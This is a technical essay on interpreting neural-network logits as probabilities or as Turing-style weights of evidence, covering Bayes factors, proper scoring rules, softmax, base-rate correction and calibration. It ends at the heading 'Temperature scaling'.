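# Neural-network logits and activations as probabilities or as evidence

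## Odds, log-odds and amounts of evidence

A neural network is a computer program that uses many weights, adjusted during training, to turn an input such as a picture or a passage of text into numbers. Some people read these numbers as probabilities, for example, 90 per cent for a particular answer. Others read them as amounts of evidence, meaning scores for and against an answer that are added together and converted into a probability only at the last step.

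In an example from the beginners' guide to TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, a network learns to recognise handwritten digits. For the first image in the test set, it returns 0.9985 for "7", 0.0014 for "3" and almost nothing for the other eight digits. Read as probabilities, these figures give a 99.85 per cent chance that the digit is a seven. The evidence reading uses the raw scores from which the network's last operation computes these figures. The score for "7" is about 6.6 higher than the score for "3", which makes a seven some 700 times as probable as a three.

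The name for the raw scores varies. TensorFlow's guide calls them "logits or log-odds scores", while a model page from PyTorch, another widely used library, calls them only "unnormalized scores". An older TensorFlow tutorial, which survives in the Korean edition *MNIST 초급*, explained a simple digit classifier wholly in terms of evidence. Each pixel counts for or against each digit, depending on the sign of a weight. The classifier adds up these contributions, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the totals into probabilities. "Evidence" also has an exact meaning in statistics, which predates these libraries by about seventy years.

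### Probability, odds and log-odds

In his wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition 2015), Alan Turing defined the probability of an event "on certain evidence" as the proportion of cases in which one may expect the event, given that evidence. In his example, if 20 per cent of men live to 70 and we know only that Hitler is a man, the probability that he will live to 70 is 0.2. If we then learn that he is 52, and half of all men of 52 reach 70, the probability becomes 0.5. Both figures are correct for the information used. Statisticians call 0.2, the probability before learning his age, the base rate or prior, and 0.5, the probability afterwards, the posterior.

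The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1-p), so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and adding one nat to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | -4.60 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | -2.20 |
| 0.2 | 1 to 4 | -1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
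| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1. Adding one nat to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996.

### Bayes' rule as a sum

Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation, and let the bar in P(H | E) stand for "given". Bayes' rule is

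P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and the same rule holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), which is often the hardest term to work out:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times a ratio: how many times likelier the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Turing called the equation the factor principle and the ratio the factor; current textbooks call the ratio the Bayes factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

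posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last term is the weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in his survey *Weight of Evidence* that "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" equals final log-odds. On Turing's figures, Hitler's age moves the log-odds from -1.39 to 0, so its weight of evidence is 1.39 nats. Counting directly gives the same weight, because every man who reaches 70 has passed 52, but only a quarter of those who die before 70 reach 52. The factor is therefore 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39.

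For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the people who take a medical test have a disease, and that the test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who do not. The prior log-odds are -4.60. A positive result is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely with the disease as without it, so it adds log 18 = 2.89 nats of evidence. The posterior log-odds are then -1.71, a probability of about 15 per cent. A negative result instead adds log (0.10/0.95) = -2.25 nats, which lowers the probability to about 0.1 per cent.

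If the same test is used in a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have the disease, and its error rates don't change, a positive result still provides 2.89 nats of evidence. The prior log-odds are now -1.39, so the posterior log-odds are 1.50 and the probability of disease is 82 per cent. The weight of evidence depends only on the test, while the posterior log-odds also depend on the population. The two are easy to confuse because both are measured in nats. The lead of 6.6 nats for "7" over "3" compares two posterior probabilities, and it equals the weight of evidence in the image only if sevens and threes were equally common to begin with. The same difficulty arises with the bias in the old tutorial, which calls it "extra evidence" but explains it as a way to make some digits more likely whatever the image, which is what a prior does.

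Good also explained why a difference between two probabilities is a poor measure of evidence. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and going from 3/4 to 1 both raise the probability by 1/4. But the first change raises the log-odds by only 1.10 nats, while no finite amount of evidence is enough to produce the second.

### Turing, Good and the units of evidence

*The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) traces these ideas to Hut 8 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where Turing led the attack on the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. The machine used three wheels chosen from eight, which allowed 336 wheel orders, too many for the codebreaking machines of the day to search. Turing's statistical method, Banburismus, cut down the search by identifying the right-hand wheel. It multiplied many Bayes factors, and taking logarithms turned the multiplication into addition.

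Turing called a factor of ten in the odds a ban, after Banbury, where printers produced the sheets for the method. He called a tenth of a ban a deciban, by analogy with the decibel. Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing also had a "natural ban" for natural logarithms, now called the nat. The bit, for logarithms to base 2, was named later. A ban is 2.30 nats, a bit is 0.69 nats and a deciban is 0.23 nats. A deciban shifts even odds to roughly 5 to 4. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can detect.

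Turing published none of this after the war, but Good did, starting in 1950 with *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. He credited Turing there and, as Zabell shows, left out Banbury. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878, though Turing did not know of it.

Turing also noticed that the average Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1, which provides a check on any number offered as a Bayes factor. In the example above, 5 per cent of people without the disease get a factor of 18 and 95 per cent get a factor of 0.105, so the average is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. A score that fails this check is not a Bayes factor, though it may still be useful for ranking cases.

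### When evidence adds

In Turing's worked example, a man has died, and the theory is that he died of heart failure, as one man in five does in this invented population. The three clues are that he died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Turing made up frequencies for each clue and got 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, or 0.98, 0.88 and 2.30 nats. Adding these to the prior log-odds of -1.39 gives 2.77 nats, or odds of 16 to 1 that he died of heart failure.

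The addition needs an assumption, which Turing spelled out. The clues must be independent of one another among men who died of heart failure, and again among men who died of something else. Statisticians call this conditional independence:

P(E1, E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H), and likewise given not H

Two clues can be conditionally independent even if they are correlated in the population as a whole. Two good tests for one disease will tend to agree because both respond to the disease. They are conditionally independent if they agree no more often than chance would predict once we know whether the patient has the disease. In that case, two positive results together carry 5.78 nats and raise the probability of disease from the 1 per cent prior to 77 per cent. If the second test only rereads the same contaminated sample, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 15 per cent. One can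 always add the weight of E1 to the weight that E2 has once E1 is known, but the latter may be very different from the weight of E2 alone.

Turing treated the letters of a cipher as independent when scoring them, though he knew they were not. He called this "not quite correct" but "a useful approximation". He also saw that adding up evidence can mislead when some hypotheses are left out. Three messages of a new type each had V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, and he asked whether this was a rule of the cipher. He guessed a prior of 1 in 5,000,000, or -15.4 nats. Each message was 676 times more likely under the rule than under random letters, so the three together added 19.5 nats, giving odds of about 60 to 1 for the rule. He then called the argument "to some extent fallacious", because he had considered only a fixed rule or pure chance. The pair might have stood for a common pair of letters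 such as TH, or the rule might have held for that day only.

### The parts of a network

An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that a unit or layer computes for a given input. A logit is a score that the network feeds into its last operation. With two possible outcomes there is one logit z, and that operation is the sigmoid, 1/(1+exp(-z)), which turns log-odds into a probability. For longer lists of outcomes networks use the softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

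p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

Adding the same constant to all K logits changes none of the probabilities, so only differences between logits have a fixed meaning. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In an example from TensorFlow's guide, an untrained network computed a logit of 1.07 for "0" on one image, which the softmax turned into a probability of 0.21. The log-odds of 0.21 are about -1.33, not 1.07, so "log-odds score" is a loose name for one of the network's ten logits.

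That output also adds up to one, even though the network was untrained, because softmax outputs always do. The image showed a 5, and the network gave that digit a probability of 0.068. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Before training, the loss on this image was 2.69 nats, worse than the 2.30 from giving all ten digits equal probability. After training, the average loss on the test images was 0.076. The next section explains why a network that minimises this loss comes to estimate real probabilities.

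Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. With more than two outcomes, the usual check covers only the top answer; *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls this top-class calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a weaker condition, which requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate. Even full calibration takes little skill. A doctor who ignored the test and told every patient "1 per cent" would be perfectly calibrated in the general population, as would a forecaster who gave every man a 0.2 chance of reaching 70.

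Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design as a series of additions. The model starts with a vector for the token at each position. Attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which work within one position, each read this vector and add a result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) treats it as the only channel between components in different layers. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last state of the stream into one logit per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

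Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate one component's contribution to each logit by passing its output alone through the unembedding, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains. Transformers also rescale the stream before the unembedding, so the contributions add exactly only once that scale is fixed. A contribution is a weight of evidence only if it is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, so it isn't enough that the contributions can be added up like Turing's decibans.

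### Four questions to ask of a probability

The digit classifier gives the probability that the image's label is "7". A language model gives the probability that a certain token comes next, which is easy to mistake for the probability that an answer is true. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model that has calibrated confidence of 0.7 in an answer. To be right as often as possible, the model should give that answer every time. The probability of producing the answer is then 1, while the probability that the answer is correct is still 0.7.

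A probability depends on the information it is based on. In Turing's example, the probability that Hitler would live to 70 was 0.2 given only that he was a man, and 0.5 given also that he was 52. Good similarly noted that the initial probability of guilt is far smaller for a random person in the world than for someone known to live in the village where the crime took place. The information also includes the list of permitted answers. A digit classifier that receives a picture of the letter A still divides all of its probability among the ten digits, much as Turing's calculation divided all of the probability between a fixed rule and chance.

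Calibration depends on which cases are counted. A positive test meant a 15 per cent probability of having the condition in the general population and 82 per cent in the clinic, and either figure would be badly calibrated in the other place. Likewise, if a network's outputs match frequencies, they do so over a particular set of inputs.

The 0.9985 is the network's probability in a definite sense, because training scored the network on that kind of output. An analyst may also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the network's activations. If the probe returns 0.9, that is the probe's probability, fitted to labels the analyst chose, and the network may not compute it anywhere. The analyst may hold a third, personal probability after seeing how often the network has been wrong about hastily written sevens.

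## Why a trained output estimates a probability

Before training, the digit classifier already returned ten positive numbers that added up to one, and gave the correct digit less than a tenth of the total. The sigmoid and the softmax only make outputs look like probabilities, while the training loss ties them to real frequencies. Under cross-entropy and certain other losses, the average loss is lowest when the network's outputs for each input equal the fractions of such inputs that carry each label.

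### The minimum of the cross-entropy

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60 per cent likely to show a shirt and 40 per cent likely to show a T-shirt. Imagine a large number of identical photos, of which a fraction η (here 0.6) carry the label "shirt". The network receives the same input each time, so it gives the same output q for "shirt" each time. Its loss is -log q on the shirts and -log(1-q) on the T-shirts, which makes the average loss

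L(q) = -η log q - (1-η) log(1-q)

The slope of this curve is

dL/dq = -η/q + (1-η)/(1-q) = (q-η) / [q(1-q)]

The slope is negative when q is below η and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = η. For the blurry photo, the average loss is 0.673 nats at an output of 0.6, 0.693 at 0.5, 0.984 at 0.9 and 1.848 at 0.99. Overconfidence raises the average loss sharply because each T-shirt adds 4.61 nats when the output for "shirt" is 0.99.

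With more than two labels, let P_i be the true fraction for label i and q_i the network's output. The average loss splits into two sums:

-Σ P_i log q_i = -Σ P_i log P_i + Σ P_i log(P_i/q_i)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the labels, which doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true fractions and the outputs. It is never negative, because log t is at most t - 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. If every P_i is positive, it follows that

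Σ P_i log(q_i/P_i) ≤ Σ P_i (q_i/P_i - 1) = Σ q_i - Σ P_i = 0

This result is called Gibbs' inequality. The divergence is zero only if q_i = P_i for every label. The expected loss over the population is the average of these losses over all inputs, so a network that can set its output for each input separately minimizes it by outputting P(label | input) for every input.

Training the network doesn't require knowing the true fractions. *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* (Xie, 2025) shows that the usual training loss, which uses only one observed label per example, has the same expected value as the loss above. The best output is still 0.6 even when every shirt and T-shirt has a label of 0 or 1.

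### Squared error and proper scoring rules

Many early networks used squared error instead. For the blurry photo, the average squared error is

η(1-q)² + (1-η)q² = (q-η)² + η(1-η)

This is also lowest at q = η, and the same calculation applies to each output when there are several labels. Richard and Lippmann (1991) gave short proofs for both losses in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. They traced the two-class result for squared error to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart.

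Other losses that seem just as reasonable have a different minimum. The average absolute error is η(1-q) + (1-η)q, or η + (1-2η)q. When η is 0.6, this falls steadily as q rises and is lowest at q = 1. Training the same sigmoid network on the same photos with this loss would therefore push its output for "shirt" toward 1 instead of 0.6.

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast and an outcome. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Cross-entropy and squared error are strictly proper. For two outcomes, absolute error is equivalent to the linear score, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows is not proper. A rule that counts only whether the top answer is right is proper but not strictly proper, because every output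 above 0.5 for the blurry photo scores the same.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier proposed the squared-error score in 1950 to stop forecasters from gaining by misreporting their probabilities. I. J. Good studied the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy stated the general property in 1956. For forecasts based on an input, the paper gives a theorem that a score is strictly proper if and only if the true conditional distribution is always its unique minimiser. These are therefore the losses whose minimum lets the output be read directly as a probability.

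Strictly proper losses all have the same best output, but they penalise other outputs differently. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) interprets a proper score as the loss someone would incur by basing decisions on the stated probabilities. For example, a doctor might treat a patient whenever the probability of disease exceeds a threshold, which depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes is. Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper score for two outcomes as a weighted total of such losses over all thresholds. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold t the weight 1/[t(1-t)], which is about 25 times as large at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent. Cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score used as a loss, therefore penalises confusing 0.01 with 0.001 far more than squared error does.

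Whether a softmax output estimates the true probability also depends on the training loss. The widely used focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1-p)^γ, where p is the output for the correct label, to give easy examples less weight. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the loss's minimum still picks the most probable class, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two classes and γ = 2, a true probability of 0.9 produces a best output of about 0.69. A known formula recovers the true probability from the output. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (Shah, Cardone and Dytso, 2026) finds that the loss raises mid-range probabilities and lowers high ones. With many classes, it can also lower very small probabilities further.

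### One softmax or several sigmoids

John Bridle, who named the softmax, noted in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990) that squared error was already known to lead to conditional probabilities. He was concerned that a network with a separate sigmoid for each class could give outputs that didn't add up to one, which suits separate yes-or-no events but not a choice of one class from a list. He proposed the softmax to fix this, along with a score equal to minus the log of the output for the correct class. He showed that if someone picked each label at random according to the network's outputs, minimising this score would maximise the chance of getting every training label right.

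*Softmax Regression* has an example with logits of 1.0 for "cat", 2.2 for "chicken" and 0.3 for "dog". The table compares the softmax outputs with what separate sigmoids would give for the same logits.

| Class | Logit | Separate sigmoid | Softmax | Log-odds of the softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.21 | -1.34 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.10 | -2.16 |

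The sigmoid outputs add up to 2.21. This would be a contradiction if each photo showed exactly one animal, but not if the classes were tags and a photo could have several. With a separate cross-entropy loss for each tag, the best output for each is the probability that the tag applies, whatever the other tags are. These probabilities don't determine how often tags occur together. Two outputs of 0.5 can be correct whether the two tags always appear together or every photo has exactly one of them. The arithmetic also doesn't keep the outputs consistent with each other, so an imperfectly trained network may give "dog" 0.8 and "animal" 0.7, even though every dog is an animal.

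The softmax assumes that exactly one listed class is correct. Raising the logit for "dog" lowers the probabilities of "cat" and "chicken", even if the photo shows all three.

As the previous section noted, adding a constant c to every softmax logit changes none of the probabilities. The reason is that c cancels out:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_i) / [exp(c) Σ exp(z_j)] = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

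Logits of 101.0, 102.2 and 100.3 give the same softmax probabilities as those in the table, while separate sigmoids would turn all three into values close to 1. Training with the softmax loss can't determine the constant c added to every logit, since the loss is the same for every value of c. In a two-class softmax model with a single layer, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to lower the loss) leaves the sum of the two classes' weights at its initial value.

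A single softmax logit is therefore not the log-odds of its class. To get the log-odds, divide the probability of class i by the total probability of all the others and take the logarithm:

log [p_i / (1 - p_i)] = z_i - log Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j)

For "cat" this is 1.0 - log(exp(2.2) + exp(0.3)) = -1.34. The logit is positive, but "cat" is unlikely because "chicken" has a much higher score. With two classes the formula reduces to z_1 - z_2, and applying a sigmoid to this difference gives the same probability as the softmax.

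### Networks compared with known posteriors

Nobody knows the true P(label | input) for real photographs, so Richard and Lippmann tested networks on artificial data for which they could calculate it. Each input was a single number, and the classes were equally common. One problem had three classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. The other had two classes with two Gaussians each, which alternated between the classes along the input axis, so the true probability of class 1 fell, rose and fell again as the input increased.

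Richard and Lippmann trained a network with 24 hidden units and sigmoid outputs, using squared error and 4,000 examples per class. Its outputs followed the true posteriors closely wherever at least one class was common. They also summed to almost one, although neither the sigmoids nor the loss required it. Two other types of network, whose outputs were unconstrained, also produced sums of about one where data were plentiful. This is good evidence that the loss, not the output function, is responsible for the sums. They suggested that normalisation techniques such as Bridle's might be unnecessary.

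Where examples were scarce, the network with sigmoid outputs did best. Of the other two types, one behaved erratically there and the other returned values near zero whatever the true posterior was. Cutting the training set to 1,000 examples per class or the network to four hidden units made the estimates worse. Squared error, cross-entropy and a softmax version with Bridle's score gave similar accuracy, but only after careful tuning of the training step size.

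Xie repeated this kind of test with softmax outputs and cross-entropy, using two equally common classes. In the easiest task, both classes had a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 and 3. The exact log-odds of the class centred on 0 are linear in x, at 4.5 - 3x. After 100 training updates, the network's output almost matched the true posterior.

Xie then gave the class centred on 0 a standard deviation of 2 and moved the other class's mean to 1. The wider class is now more probable at both ends of the range, so the posterior crosses one half twice, at about -0.2 and 2.8. The network needed about 1,000 updates to learn this shape reasonably well. When Xie moved the narrower class's mean back to 3, the posterior kept a similar shape, but the network had still not learned the right-hand crossing after 10,000 updates. Xie suggests that too few examples fell in that region. The figures fit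 this explanation, since only about one example in 2,000 lies beyond the right-hand crossing, which is now at about 6.4, compared with about one in 18 in the version that the network learned.

A network can have a nearly optimal average loss and still give badly wrong probabilities for rare inputs, because those inputs are too few to affect the average much.

Researchers have since run similar tests on transformers. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes four kinds of task in which an exact formula gives the posterior. Two of them use a new rule or process for every training example, so memorising the examples does not help. In the follow-up *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), a transformer with 2.8 million parameters also had to infer which class of rule had produced its examples. It matched the exact calculation when its architecture could represent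 the relevant structure. The predictions of five leading language models without this training shifted in the right direction but did not match the exact calculation. These tests mainly measure the gap between the entropy of the model's prediction and that of the exact posterior. A small gap is weaker evidence than a match between the probabilities themselves, since (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) have the same entropy.

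### What the result assumes

The derivations describe the lowest possible expected loss, which a real network may not reach. As *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) points out, a proper loss does not by itself determine accuracy on finite samples, calibration when the model has the wrong form, or performance when the class base rates change. For a trained output to estimate a probability, four conditions have to hold at least approximately.

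- **The network is flexible enough.** It must be able to represent the function that takes each input to its posterior. If it had only a bias and ignored the input, its best output would be the base rate.
- **The training set is large enough.** It must show how often each label occurs in every region of the input space that matters.
- **The optimisation succeeds.** Gradient descent can stop early or settle on weights that are not the best available.
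- **The test cases resemble the training cases.** In particular, the same input must have the same label probabilities in both.

A more flexible network needs more data. If every training photo is different, each appears with only one label, and the observed fraction for that label is 1. A network flexible enough to treat each photo separately can lower its training loss by moving its outputs towards 0 and 1, even when the true fraction is 0.6. *Softmax Regression* describes a simple case, in which a single-layer classifier gets every training example right. Doubling all its weights then leaves its decisions unchanged but lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps moving the outputs towards 0 and 1. Such overconfidence is common in large trained networks, as the next section describes.

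The true posterior can stay correct when the mix of inputs changes. If blurry photos become more common but 60 per cent of them still show shirts, 0.6 remains the right output. An imperfect network may still do worse, because inputs that were rare in training, like those beyond 6.4 in Xie's hardest task, may now be common.

The output estimates the probability of the recorded label rather than of the true condition. Suppose annotators mark one in ten unmistakable tumours as normal. The best output for such an image is then 0.9, even though a tumour is certainly present.

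Richard and Lippmann proposed a simple check: the average output for each class over the training data should equal that class's frequency in the data. A large difference shows that the outputs are not accurate posterior probabilities. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because a network that returned the class frequencies for every input would also pass.

### Correcting for a different base rate

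Developers often break the condition on test cases deliberately. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, discusses a network that classifies medical images as tumour or normal. Tumours are so rare in screening that only an enormous natural sample would contain a good variety of them. He suggests training on a set with a larger share of tumours and correcting the outputs afterwards. The correction divides each output by the class's base rate in training, multiplies it by the base rate in use, and rescales the results to add up to one.

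Suppose that half the training images show tumours, that 1 per cent of those in use do, and that the network outputs 0.9 for "tumour". The unscaled results are

tumour: 0.9 / 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.018

normal: 0.1 / 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.198

The corrected probability of a tumour is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198), or about 0.083. The output of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20 nats. The training base rate contributed nothing to this, because the logarithm of even odds is zero. Adding the new prior log-odds of -4.60 gives -2.40, which again corresponds to a probability of 0.083. With a softmax over several classes, the same correction adds to each logit the logarithm of the ratio of that class's new base rate to its old one.

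The network needs no retraining, and the new base rates can come from medical statistics rather than new images. But the correction assumes that tumours look the same in both settings, and that normal tissue does too. If the training tumours came from patients with advanced disease and screening finds mostly small, early ones, changing the base rate won't fix the output.

The correction also magnifies small errors in outputs close to 1. In this example, it changes an output of 0.99 to 0.50 and an output of 0.999 to 0.91. An error of 0.9 percentage points on balanced data can therefore become an error of 41 points in screening.

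For the same reason, training a network more often on the examples it gets wrong can make its probability estimates inaccurate. Bishop warns against this, as do Richard and Lippmann. It changes how often each kind of example occurs in training, and this is usually harder to correct for than a change of base rate.

### Uncertainty about the weights

Even if all the cases come from the same population, a finite training set doesn't determine the weights exactly. Training finds one set of weights with a low loss, but other sets nearby may fit the data almost as well. *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* (Denker and LeCun, 1990) treats these alternatives as a bell-shaped distribution around the fitted weights. The distribution is narrow for weights where any change would raise the loss sharply, and wide where the loss hardly changes.

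They then calculated how this spread affects the network's output for a particular input. In their approximation, the variance of output j is

σ_j² = Σ_i g_ji² / (β h_i)

Here g_ji is the rate at which output j changes with weight i, h_i is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight, and β expresses overall confidence in the training data. The output is uncertain when it depends strongly on weights that the data barely constrain. The network produces an error bar with its best guess. Denker and LeCun acknowledged, however, that β is hard to measure.

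They used a separate calibration set of labelled images to turn outputs into probabilities. They plotted the network's outputs for these images as points, then estimated the probability of each digit for a new image from the labels of the points near its output. The points for 0 and 1 formed distinct clusters, while those for 3 and 5 were much harder to separate. The full method spreads each point out according to its error bar. After what they called "some ruthless approximations", it reduces to a form of softmax in which each digit has its own scaling factor.

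Averaging over plausible weights can give a different probability from the trained network's output. Suppose two sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and for a new image one gives 0.99 for "3" and the other gives 0.21. An analyst with no reason to prefer either set should use the average, 0.60. A network trained once has only one of these sets, so it returns either 0.99 or 0.21. More training data would probably rule out one set and change the analyst's probability. It wouldn't change the 0.6 for the blurry shirt, because the photo doesn't contain enough information to settle the label.

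## Calibration and the scale of the logits

Training with cross-entropy encourages calibration but does not guarantee it. Much of the calibration error in trained classifiers arises because the logits are all too large or too small in magnitude, even though the network ranks its answers sensibly.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a two-class network makes 200 predictions on test images. An analyst sorts them into bins by confidence, the probability the network gives to its top answer, and counts how many answers in each bin are correct.

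| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the confidence. Calibrated outputs lie on the diagonal, and these three points lie below it, so the network is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out. The expected calibration error, or ECE, takes this into account by weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions:

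ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09

The measured ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes two biases that work in opposite directions. Wide bins can lower the ECE because errors within a bin cancel. If half the predictions in a bin had a confidence of 0.72 and were right 78 per cent of the time, and the other half had 0.78 and were right 72 per cent of the time, the gap would be zero although every prediction was off by 0.06. Narrow bins raise the ECE because each holds few predictions, so its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance. A perfectly calibrated network that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 will still show an average gap of about 0.10 in bins of 10 predictions, against 0.01 in bins of 1,000. This chance error is larger for less accurate networks, which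 can distort comparisons. In one family of image classifiers, Minderer and colleagues found that the more accurate networks had either the higher or the lower ECE, depending on the number of bins.

The log loss (the cross-entropy on test data) needs no bins, but it is the sum of the calibration error and the refinement error, which depends on how well the outputs separate easy cases from hard ones. If all the predictions in each bin of the table have the bin's average confidence, the log loss is 0.588 nats. Replacing each confidence with the share correct in its bin lowers the loss to 0.544 nats, which is the refinement error. The reduction of 0.044 nats is the calibration error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the calibration error is the largest reduction in log loss that any function applied to the outputs could achieve. A high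 log loss may therefore mean only that the images are hard. The log loss is also sensitive to a few extreme outputs, because one wrong answer at a confidence of 0.999 adds 6.9 nats, as much as ten wrong answers at 0.5.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this result to estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to one part of the test data and measure how much it lowers a suitable loss on the rest. A correction learned from limited data can't beat the best possible one, so the estimate is on average too low, while the binned ECE tends to be too high. Their estimator was the most accurate of five on tasks with more than two classes and a known true error. These tasks were built from the classifiers in *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods.

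### Why logits grow during training

With two classes, a logit gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. Tripling every logit therefore raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.998, but it doesn't change the network's answers or the ranking of the images by confidence.

Widening the gap from 2 to 6 does change the loss, which falls from 0.127 to 0.002 nats when the answer is right and rises from 2.13 to 6.00 when it is wrong. If all the gaps are 2, tripling them lowers the average loss only if more than 96.9 per cent of the answers are right. On a test set with 90 per cent right, tripling them raises the average from 0.33 to 0.60. On a training set that the network classifies perfectly, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss, as the previous section noted.

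Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the logits grow. They studied a two-class classifier with a single layer, trained on data that some setting of its weights can separate without error. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is a fixed vector, the one that separates the classes with the widest margin, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm arises because an example that the classifier already gets right by a large logit z pushes on the weights with a force of about exp(-z). If z grows at that rate, it is roughly log t.

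For the training examples closest to the boundary, the odds the network gives the correct label therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps. Reaching a logit of 6 takes about 55 times as many steps as reaching a logit of 2. The extra four nats come from further passes over the same examples, without any new evidence, so the network's confidence depends partly on how long it was trained.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a multi-layer network that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.

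| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

On new images, the network's accuracy improved, but its log loss more than doubled because it became much more confident in the answers it still got wrong.

The theorem covers single-layer classifiers and some restricted deeper ones. In practice, developers can limit the growth by stopping training early or using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the training set contains identical photos with different labels, like the blurry shirts of the previous section, no network can separate it, and the loss is lowest at finite logits.

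Early stopping on validation loss involves a compromise between calibration error and refinement error. In a network that Berta and colleagues trained for *Rethinking Early Stopping*, the two errors were lowest at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimized neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error and correcting the calibration afterwards.

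### Temperature scaling

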